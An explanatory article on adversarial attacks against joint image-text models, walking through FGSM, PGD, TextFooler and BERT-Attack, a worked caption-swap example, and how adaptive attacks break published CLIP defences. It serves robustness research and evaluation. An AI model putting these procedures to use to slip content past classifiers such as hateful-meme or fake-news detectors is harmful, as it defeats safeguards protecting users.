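# FGSM, PGD and TextFooler attacks on joint image-text models, and how image and text attacks interact

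## What is a joint image-text model, and how is its robustness measured?

A joint image-text model takes an image and a text and gives one judgement on the pair, which may be a label, a match score or an answer to a question. These two kinds of input are called modalities. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model judge wrongly, though a person would see or read much the same thing. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) change an image's pixels, while TextFooler replaces words in a text with near-synonyms. Researchers devised all three for models with a single modality. With a joint model, an attacker can alter the image, the text or both. The model's robustness is the degree to which its judgements stay correct under such attacks.

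Detecting hateful memes is a convenient example of a task for joint image-text models. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset of 10,000 memes for testing classifiers on this task. One example pairs a picture of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is insulting only in combination. Replacing the skunk with roses, or the caption with "skunks have a very particular smell", removes the insult. The dataset includes many such harmless variants, so a classifier that uses only the image or only the text does badly. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful and harmless memes, a text-only model reached 62.8% accuracy, the image-only models between 52% and 53%, the best joint model 69.5%, and people 84.7%.

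Swapping the skunk for roses does not count as an attack, because it changes the meme's meaning and a good classifier should change its label too. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) tried to flip the labels given by classifiers trained on these memes, while keeping each meme's original meaning for human users. They added noise to the picture, or put emojis, typos, odd fonts and split words into the caption. They also ran a variant with unlimited random edits to the text, but concede that it breaks their own condition because nobody could read the result, so it serves only as an upper bound.

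### Encoders, embeddings and fusion

To compare a picture with a sentence, a joint image-text model first turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents its content. The neural network that does this is called an encoder. Joint models differ mainly in what they do next with the two embeddings. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) divides joint models into aligned and fused models, and later work on attacks has kept this division.

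CLIP is the standard aligned model. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings, and it scores a pair by their cosine similarity:

score = (e_image · e_text) / (‖e_image‖ ‖e_text‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. No part of the network takes in both the image and the text. Attack studies commonly use two versions of CLIP. The first has a vision transformer as its image encoder, which cuts the image into patches, and the second uses a convolutional network, an older type.

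ALBEF and TCL are fused models, which share an architecture but were trained differently. They too have separate encoders, with twelve layers for images and six for text, but a further six-layer multimodal encoder combines the two embeddings into a single joint one. Inside this encoder, each word can draw on different parts of the image. An attacker who changes a word in the caption can therefore also alter what information ALBEF uses from the image, whereas in CLIP the image embedding stays the same.

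Many classifiers are built more simply, by joining a ready-made image network to a ready-made language model. Early fusion joins their features before classification. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that takes 2,048 numbers from each of two X-ray views and 768 from the written report, joins them into one list of 4,864, and passes the list through a single layer that classifies the case as normal or abnormal. In late fusion, an image classifier and a text classifier each make a prediction, and a small final layer learns how to weigh the two. Ensemble fusion replaces that learned layer with a sum of the two classifiers' output scores, so the classifier with the more extreme scores prevails when they disagree.

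Papers define these terms differently. Evtimov and colleagues use "mid fusion" for concatenating features and reserve "early fusion" for transformers that take in word tokens and image features together. Their "late fusion" model averages features, while Kiela and colleagues describe a "late fusion" baseline that averages output scores. Two results for "late fusion" may therefore concern different kinds of network.

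Most experiments on these models use one of a few tasks:

- Image-text retrieval: find the image that belongs to a caption, or the caption that belongs to an image. CLIP ranks candidates by cosine similarity; ALBEF and TCL use that similarity to make a shortlist, then rank it again with the multimodal encoder.
- Visual entailment: decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it, or does neither.
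- Meme or news classification: label a picture with its text as hateful or harmless, genuine or fake.
- Visual question answering: answer a written question about an image.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. For a classifier it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when p = 0.1. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Training uses the slopes for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the slopes for the input to change the input and raise the loss.

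Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, write the loss as J(f(x; θ), y), for a model f with parameters θ, an input x and a correct answer y. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes J(f(x + δ; θ), y) as large as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong answer and looks for a change that makes the loss for that answer small. With only two labels, the two aims are the same. Retrieval has no labels in this sense, so the attacker needs to optimize a different quantity. Zhang and colleagues push an attacked embedding away from the original one, while Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, lower the cosine similarity between an image and its captions. A pixel value can go from 120 to 121, but there is no equally small step from the word "smell" to another word,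 so text attacks have to search among whole replacements.

A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has neither and must either work from the target's outputs or develop the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target. Evtimov and colleagues argue that real attackers often have a level of access between these two, and they tested five levels. The table gives their results for changes to the image alone.

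| What the attacker has | How they alter the image | Originally correct memes that flip |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Follow its gradients | 98% |
| Its training data | Train a similar classifier and attack that | 44% |
| Its public image-feature component | Imitate the features of an image with the opposite label | 45% |
| Other public vision models | Attack several of them at once | 12–17% |
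| No expertise | Add random noise | 5–8% |

The rows cover different kinds of classifiers. The 98% is for models whose image network was included in the training. Others took their features from a ready-made object detector, which gradients could not pass through from end to end. Access to the parameters helps only as far as the attacker can use the gradients, and a two-step attack with full access flipped only 24% on these models. Evtimov and colleagues call that figure a lower bound. The 45% also comes from models of this kind.

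Attackers also work within a perturbation budget, the largest change that the experimenter allows. For images, this is usually a bound ε on the change to each red, green and blue value, written |x′ − x| ≤ ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each one change by up to two steps. Retrieval studies have used this budget from 2022 to 2026, including *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026). *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) uses a larger budget of 8/255, and the meme experiments use 0.1, which is about 25 steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

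For text, the budget limits the number or share of words that an attack may change. The same retrieval studies allow one changed word per caption, whereas the X-ray study replaced 20% or 40% of the words in a report. Evtimov and colleagues, who altered characters, instead capped the edit distance, a measure of how far two strings differ. Limiting the number of changed words does not limit how much each replacement changes the meaning. Ren and colleagues note that earlier retrieval attacks restricted only the number of replacements, though *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* accepts only words above a similarity threshold. After synonym replacement, one X-ray report reads "The lungs are brighten" and another "The lungs are authorize", where the original presumably had "clear". Both edits fit the budget, but a doctor probably would not read either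 report as equivalent to the original.

Pixel and word budgets have no common unit. A pixel budget limits how much each colour value can change but lets them all change at once, while a word budget limits how many words change and may leave the size of each change open. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used for CLIP, has 150,528 colour values. At ε = 2/255 each can take up to five levels, so the number of possible altered images has about 105,000 digits. A twelve-word caption with one word replaced, and ten candidates per word, has only 120 altered versions. Yet replacing one word may change what the caption says, while shifting colour values by two levels is unlikely to change what a picture shows. If an image attack at 2/255 beats a one-word text attack, the result applies to those two budgets, and changing either one could reverse it. Matching the budgets would require human judgements,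 for instance by finding the ε and the number of words at which people notice the change equally often.

### Accuracy, recall and the two success rates

Accuracy is the share of correct judgements. It misleads where one label is much commoner than the other. In the X-ray data about 36% of cases are normal, so a program that always answered "abnormal" would score 64%. The X-ray study therefore also reports F1, which combines precision (how many of the cases given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve the label get it):

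F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that never uses the label "normal" has an F1 of zero for that label. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels. *HateProof* (2023), a study of attacks on meme classifiers, reports drops in macro-F1 of up to 10%.

Retrieval studies use recall at rank 1, the share of queries for which a correct match comes first in the list. Recall at rank 10 is the share with a correct match among the first ten. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* that, before any attack, ALBEF's recall at rank 1 is 95.9% and 85.6% for the two directions of search on the Flickr30K dataset, and 77.6% and 60.7% on the harder MSCOCO.

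The most common measure of an attack is its "attack success rate", which papers define in two ways. The first is the share of originally correct cases that the attack makes wrong. Evtimov and colleagues use this definition for memes because their classifiers were only about 60% accurate before the attack, and errors that already existed should not count as successes. Ren and colleagues apply the same idea to retrieval, counting originally correct matches that drop out of the top k places. The second definition is the score before the attack minus the score after it. *AdvCLIP* (2023) uses this one, with mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, as the score in place of recall.

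Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 queries correctly. An attack makes 480 of those 600 answers wrong, while 20 of the 400 that were already wrong become right. The share of correct answers that flip is 480/600, or 80%. Recall falls from 60% to 14%, a loss of 46 points. For this model, the loss in recall could never exceed 60 points, even if the attack spoiled every answer. *VEAttack* (2025) uses a third measure, the share of all attacked queries whose match is missing from the top k, whether or not the model found it before the attack. In this example that share is 86%, and it would be 40% with no attack.

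Published figures differ by even more than this. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 32.31% for Co-Attack, their attack on both inputs, when CLIP with a vision transformer searches MSCOCO for the image that fits a caption. Ren and colleagues report 98.22% for the same attack, model, dataset and budgets. Zhang's 2022 paper never defines its success rate, but the figures look like points of recall lost, because they rise from 32.31 at rank 1 to 64.67 at rank 10, as they would if the model had more recall to lose at rank 10. Ren's figures fall from 98.22 to 94.32 over the same ranks, as expected if they count flips, since pushing a match out of the first ten places is harder than pushing it out of first place. The papers also list different step sizes for the image attack, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Zhang's percentages can safely be compared with one another,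 but not with the later ones.

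## How do FGSM and PGD alter an image?

FGSM and PGD both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives one slope for every colour value. FGSM computes these slopes once and shifts every value up or down by the full budget ε. PGD makes many smaller shifts and recomputes the slopes after each one. Attacks on joint models use the same update rules but often need a different loss.

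### FGSM: a single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from a linear approximation. If the change δ to an image x is small, the loss J changes by roughly the sum of each slope times each shift:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g₁ to gₙ are the slopes at x, one for each of the n colour values. The budget only requires each shift to lie between −ε and ε, so the attacker can choose every shift separately. Where the slope is positive, the best shift is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. How steep the slope is makes no difference to the choice. This gives the formula

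x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

in which ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes. Take an "image" of only three values, with slopes 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and ε = 0.01. The shifts are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss should rise by about 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.008. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong answer and subtracts the sign term instead of adding it.

Shifts too small to notice can change a model's answer because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear score, which is the sum of each colour value times a weight. If an attacker shifts each of the n values by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. An image of the size that CLIP takes has n = 150,528 values. With ε = 8/255 and every weight of size 0.001, each value contributes only about 0.00003, but together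 they move the score by about 4.7. With random signs, most contributions would cancel, and the score would typically move by √n · εm, or about 0.012. The signed change therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of values.

Suppose the score is the log-odds of the correct label and the model starts out 90% sure. The signed change cuts its confidence to about 7%, while the random change leaves it at 89.9%. Evtimov and colleagues found a similar contrast between random noise and gradient attacks in their meme classifiers. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) gives the same explanation for CLIP: random noise spreads over all directions in pixel space and has only a tiny component in the direction that raises the loss.

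For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white, but that budget would be enormous for a photograph. At the same ε, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In a photograph, ε = 0.007 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The success of such a crude method supports this view, though it does not show that the linear approximation holds across the whole budget.

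### PGD: many small steps

Where the loss curves, FGSM can fail outright. Suppose an attacker may change one colour value by δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.1, and the loss changes by

δ − 20δ²

At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM jumps to 0.1, where the loss has changed by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, making the image easier to classify. The slope at any point is 1 − 40δ, which falls to zero at 0.025 and is negative beyond it. PGD, started at 0 with a step of 0.025, moves to 0.025 and stops there because the slope is zero. The loss has risen by 0.0125, the largest increase possible within this budget.

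The standard form of PGD comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker works inside the ε-box, the set of all images whose every colour value lies within ε of the original:

1. Start from a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by a step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
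4. Project back onto the box: where a value has moved more than ε from the original, reset it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip any value that is not a valid colour, for instance one above 255.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))))

With ε = 8, the box around a colour value of 250 runs from 242 to 258, but no colour value can exceed 255. If PGD's random start is 253, α = 2 and the slope stays positive, the value rises to 255 and then to 257. The projection would allow 257, but clipping resets it to 255. If the slope later turns negative, the value falls by 2 at each step, to 242 at the lowest. FGSM always moves a value by the full ε unless clipping limits the change.

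These differences affect how robust a model appears. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist PGD, with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same throughout, so the drop of about ten points from FGSM to twenty-step PGD is due to the change of attack.

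They describe attack and defence together as one min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most damaging change to a given image. Adversarial training tries to solve the outer minimization, which is the defender's search for parameters that make even that change do little harm. FGSM and PGD approximate the inner maximum. Neither is guaranteed to find it, so a model's accuracy under these attacks is only an upper bound on its robustness, which a better attack may lower.

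How close PGD gets to the maximum loss has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) used a stronger set of attacks and lowered the network's accuracy only from a previously reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The drop was far larger for many other defended models.

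### Which loss to use in a joint model

To attack the image in a joint model, the attacker holds the text fixed and computes slopes for the colour values only. The simplest case is CLIP as a classifier. The user writes one prompt per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. *Robust CLIP* (2024) points out that the fixed prompts turn the image encoder into an ordinary image classifier, so standard attacks apply. In the usual procedure, which Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) describe in *Beyond False Stability*, the attacker divides the cosine similarities by a constant called the temperature, converts them to probabilities, and runs PGD on the loss for the correct class. With a typical temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.30 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" give "dog" a probability of 99.3%, even though the attacker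 needs to overcome a difference of only 0.05 in cosine similarity.

In a fused model such as ALBEF, the gradient flows back from the output through the multimodal encoder and then the image encoder to the pixels. The text stays fixed, but it affects the gradient, so the same image with a different caption generally gets a different perturbation.

For retrieval, which has no class labels, Zhang and colleagues increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the embeddings of the attacked and original images. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For fused models, they can apply the same measure to the joint embedding. *VEAttack* lowers the cosine similarity between attacked and original image features. Malik and colleagues also test a loss that adds up such differences over several layers of the image encoder.

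| What the attacker raises | Needs class labels | Depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for the correct class or answer | Yes | Yes |
| Distance between attacked and original image embedding | No | No |
| Distance between attacked and original joint embedding | No | Yes |
| Mismatch between the image and its captions | No | Yes |

If the attack tries to increase the distance between the original and altered images' embeddings, FGSM alone would change nothing. The two embeddings start out identical, so their distance is at its minimum of zero and every slope is zero. For example, if a one-number embedding were 3x, the squared distance after a change of δ would be 9δ², with slope 18δ, which is zero at δ = 0, positive just above it and negative just below. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, therefore add a small perturbation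 before the one-step attack and start PGD from a random point. A random start mainly helps the attacker explore the box when the loss uses labels, but some displacement is essential with an embedding distance, and its direction can decide which way the attack goes.

An attacker can also move an image's embedding closer to that of another image. Petrov and Kwiatkowska show that this works against a private classifier built on a public encoder. They altered pictures of cats so that their embeddings resembled those of dogs, and the classifier classified them as dogs. Success is harder to judge without labels. One of their criteria is whether the attacked image's embedding is closer to another image's embedding than to the original's.

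Attacking only the image encoder also takes less computation, which matters most for large models that generate text. *VEAttack* needed about an eighth of the computation of a white-box attack on the full system, and *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) saves memory and time by computing gradients only for the image encoder.

An attack that maximizes embedding distance can shift the embedding a long way without producing a wrong answer. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, compared this loss with the label loss on an undefended CLIP, using PGD at ε = 4/255. The label loss reduced average accuracy on six datasets to 0.03%, while the embedding distance left it at 10.04%, and at 25.10% on one of the six. Results also depend on which part of the embedding is attacked. When Zhang and colleagues attacked images in ALBEF, their attack's success rate against caption retrieval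 on Flickr30K was 20.5% if they targeted only the summary token of the joint embedding, and 60.0% if they targeted all of it. An image attack may therefore perform poorly because of the loss it uses rather than because the model is robust.

The perturbation also reflects the encoder's design. Rashid and Rivas (2024), in *AI Safety in Practice*, applied FGSM to a captioning model whose vision transformer splits each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The difference between the original and the attacked image showed a pattern of squares.

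### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

PGD's step size is easy to get wrong. With the loss change δ − 20δ² from above and a step of 0.04, PGD moves from 0 to 0.04, finds a negative slope, returns to 0 and repeats. However many steps it takes, it never gains more than 0.008. Croce and Hein saw a similar effect in real networks, where the loss levelled off after a few iterations, so taking many steps did not guarantee a strong attack. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If too few steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. In the example, halving the step from 0.04 to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 leads to the maximum at 0.025. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps with a fixed step size of 1.25, presumably in 255ths, within a budget of 2/255. Each step was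 therefore more than half the budget, whereas a quarter of the budget most often worked best among the three fixed sizes that Croce and Hein compared.

The loss itself can also fail. Suppose a classifier's score for the correct label exceeds its only rival by 110. The rival's probability is then about 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero. Every slope becomes zero and PGD cannot move. If someone divides all scores by 100, each label stays the same, but the rival's probability becomes 25% and the gradient returns. One defended CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 40.22% under Croce and Hein's full set of attacks. They propose a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores z:

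DLR = −(z_correct − z_best other) / (z_highest − z_third highest)

If the correct label has a score of 10 and the other two have scores of 8 and 5, the formula gives −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying all three scores by a thousand gives the same result. The formula needs at least three classes and the targeted version needs at least four, so neither can be used unmodified on a meme classifier with two labels.

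Such failures are cases of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding attacks although successful attacks exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They distinguish three causes:

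- A step in the defence has no usable derivative, as when it rounds pixel values. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- The defence includes randomness, so that one gradient is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- The computation is so long that gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid this.

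Athalye and colleagues also list signs that masking is likely: FGSM beats PGD, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds successful changes that gradients miss, or a larger budget does not help the attacker. With no limit on the change, any attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of image classifiers for voting, reports a model that still had 16% accuracy against one iterative attack at ε = 255/255, which allows any change. Accuracy should have been zero, so the attack had failed.

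Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test with no settings to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with the usual loss and one with the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One model's accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with the usual loss but 0.00% with the DLR loss.

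AutoAttack is not always run in full on joint models. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), which proposes a defence for CLIP, uses only the two Auto-PGD attacks to limit computation. This leaves out Square Attack, the only component unaffected by gradient masking. AutoAttack also works on class scores, so it does not directly fit retrieval, where researchers still have to choose a loss themselves.

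In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the loss around it, which even the full test does not do. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences this way, although nearly all had already undergone some adaptive testing. They argue that no automatic procedure can replace designing an attack for each defence. They also say the loss should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. The comparison on CLIP suggests that embedding distance does not meet this condition for a classifier.

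Su and Balogh propose a defence for CLIP that scored well against ordinary PGD but much worse against an adaptive attack. The defence makes five flipped or rotated copies of a picture and records how the embedding shifts for each. If the shifts agree in direction, it treats the picture as attacked and corrects the embedding along that direction. Average accuracy on thirteen datasets was 80.94% under ordinary PGD, compared with 60.20% on unaltered pictures. Su and Balogh investigated why accuracy was higher under attack. They explain that PGD with the label loss pushes the embedding straight away from the correct class, so the defence can detect the direction and push it back. On six datasets, accuracy rose from 81.36% at ε = 4/255 to 88.74% at ε = 127.5/255. With the larger budget, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so the high accuracy shows only that PGD was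 failing. When Su and Balogh adapted the attack by switching to an embedding loss, accuracy fell to 37.51%.

Su and Balogh then ran PGD on the whole pipeline, including the correction. On another selection of six datasets, accuracy fell from 76.67% under ordinary PGD to 7.21%. The earlier defence from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* fell from 16.46% to 1.28% under an attack adapted to it. Both are still slightly better than no defence, but testing with ordinary PGD overstated the robustness of each more than tenfold.

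Many results for CLIP defences come from tests in which the attacker does not know about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports a gain of 52.41 points in accuracy under ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. It assumes that the attacker has the model's weights but does not know about the defence, so the figure applies only while the defence stays secret.

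## How does TextFooler alter a sentence?

FGSM and PGD can shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, but words cannot be changed this gradually. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, and a white-box attacker can compute the slope of the loss for each number. However, most vectors do not correspond to any word. Suppose "dog" has the vector (1.0, 0.2) and its nearest neighbour, "cat", has (0.7, 0.6). Changing each number by 0.05 can give (0.95, 0.25), which is still closest to "dog". A step long enough to reach another word may land on an unrelated one, and the slope is a poor predictor of the loss that far away.

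*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* reports FGSM and PGD attacks on CLIP's text input as well as its images. The text attacks presumably altered the word vectors, since neither method can substitute words. If so, there may be no caption that someone could type to repeat the attack.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) presents TextFooler, a black-box attack on text classifiers that uses only their predictions and confidence scores, not their gradients.

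### Ranking words and choosing replacements

The attack begins by measuring how much each word matters to the model. It deletes the words one at a time and queries the model after each deletion. Let F_Y(X) be the model's score for the correct label Y on the text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. As long as the label stays the same, the importance of w is the fall in that score:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

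If deleting w flips the label to Z, TextFooler adds the rise in the score for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

TextFooler sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. Starting with the most important remaining word, it then does the following:

1. Fetch the word's 50 nearest neighbours from a set of counter-fitted word vectors, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
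2. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if the sentence embedding changes too much.
4. Query the model with each sentence that is left. If any of them flips the label, return the one most similar to the original sentence and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the score for the correct label most, and go on to the next word.

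Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "cheap" and "expensive" are close together. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The sentence embeddings in step 3 come from a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder.

TextFooler's released program uses a word threshold of 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.7, according to a comment in the code of TextAttack, a library that reproduces published attacks on text and also uses 0.5. The lower threshold allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between two word vectors, rather than 46. The paper gives no value for the sentence threshold. The program sets it to 0.5 but omits a division by π, which makes the check stricter. It accepts sentence embeddings up to 29 degrees apart, while the correct formula would accept up to 90.

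TextAttack's version skips the sentence check for any text shorter than 15 words, which includes most captions. It also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. Its list of stop words protects "not", "behind" and "under", but the attack may still replace "two", "left" and any word for a colour or object in a caption.

### A worked example on a caption

An attacker can use TextFooler on a joint model by keeping the image fixed and submitting it with every altered text. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) does this with BERT-Attack, a method closely related to TextFooler. All scores in the following example are invented.

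A photograph shows a brown dog chasing a ball on a beach. A joint model has to decide whether the caption "A brown dog chases a ball on the beach" matches it, and gives "match" a score of 0.90 and "mismatch" 0.10. Deleting the content words one at a time gives these results:

| Deleted word | Score for "match" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| ball | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| beach | 0.76 | 0.14 |
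| chases | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| brown | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Without "dog", the label flips to "mismatch" with a score of 0.60, so the importance of "dog" is (0.90 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.00. TextFooler replaces this word first. Suppose the candidates from the word vectors are "puppy", "hound", "canine", "wolf" and "barking". The part-of-speech check removes "barking" and the sentence check removes "wolf". The score for "match" is 0.81 with "puppy", 0.72 with "hound" and 0.64 with "canine". None of these flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "canine", which has the lowest score, and goes on to "ball".

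Two candidates for "ball" pass the checks. "Sphere" lowers the score to 0.46 and "balloon" lowers it to 0.38, and both flip the label. The sentence similarity to the original is 0.93 with "sphere" and 0.90 with "balloon", so TextFooler returns "A brown canine chases a sphere on the beach". The attack has used 15 queries: one for the original caption, nine for the deletions (stop words included), three for "dog" and two for "ball".

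The new caption is odd but still true of the photograph, so the model's answer is wrong and the attack has succeeded. If the caption with "balloon" had scored slightly higher on sentence similarity, TextFooler would have returned it instead, and "mismatch" would have been the right answer because the photograph shows no balloon. TextFooler's checks compare text only with other text, not with the image.

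### Results on text classifiers

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test texts from each of several datasets. The table shows results for BERT, a widely used language model, which they had trained further on each task.

| Task (dataset) | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of one-sentence film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
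| Sentiment of long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Topic of news items (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Genuine or fake news (Fake) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

An older type of network fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB, with 5.1% of the words changed.

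The entailment tasks are the most similar to judging an image with a text, because they work like visual entailment with a first sentence in place of the image. TextFooler alters only the second sentence, so the first stays fixed, as an image would. SNLI's sentences also derive from image captions. At eight words per sentence, a change of 18.5% is about one and a half words.

Much of the effect comes from ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR and 59.2% on SNLI.

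The altered texts are less effective against models other than the one they were made for. On IMDB, the two older networks correctly classified 84% and 85% of the texts that had fooled BERT. On SNLI, which has much shorter texts, two other models correctly classified 58% and 55%. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a comparison of several text attacks, also found that TextFooler's examples transferred worst between models.

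Training on TextFooler's examples gave mixed results. Jin and colleagues used it to raise BERT's accuracy under attack on the MR dataset from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris, Lifland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found no significant change in robustness (*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, 2020). Rocamora et al. report that a robust text encoder improves retrieval under attack for CLIP, a joint image-text model (*Robustness in Both Domains*, 2025).

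### BERT-Attack, random synonyms and misspellings

*Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most attacks on joint models swap words on the text side. These attacks often use BERT-Attack rather than TextFooler. BERT-Attack, introduced in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), takes replacement words from BERT. BERT learned by filling gaps in text, so it can propose words that suit the whole sentence, whereas TextFooler looks up each word's neighbours in an embedding space without regard to context.

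BERT-Attack ranks words by masking them, rather than deleting them as TextFooler does. It then runs the unmasked sentence through BERT once and takes the most likely words at each position as candidates. The original word stays visible in this step because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Even so, BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Li and colleagues filter out antonyms for sentiment tasks, but admit that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words.

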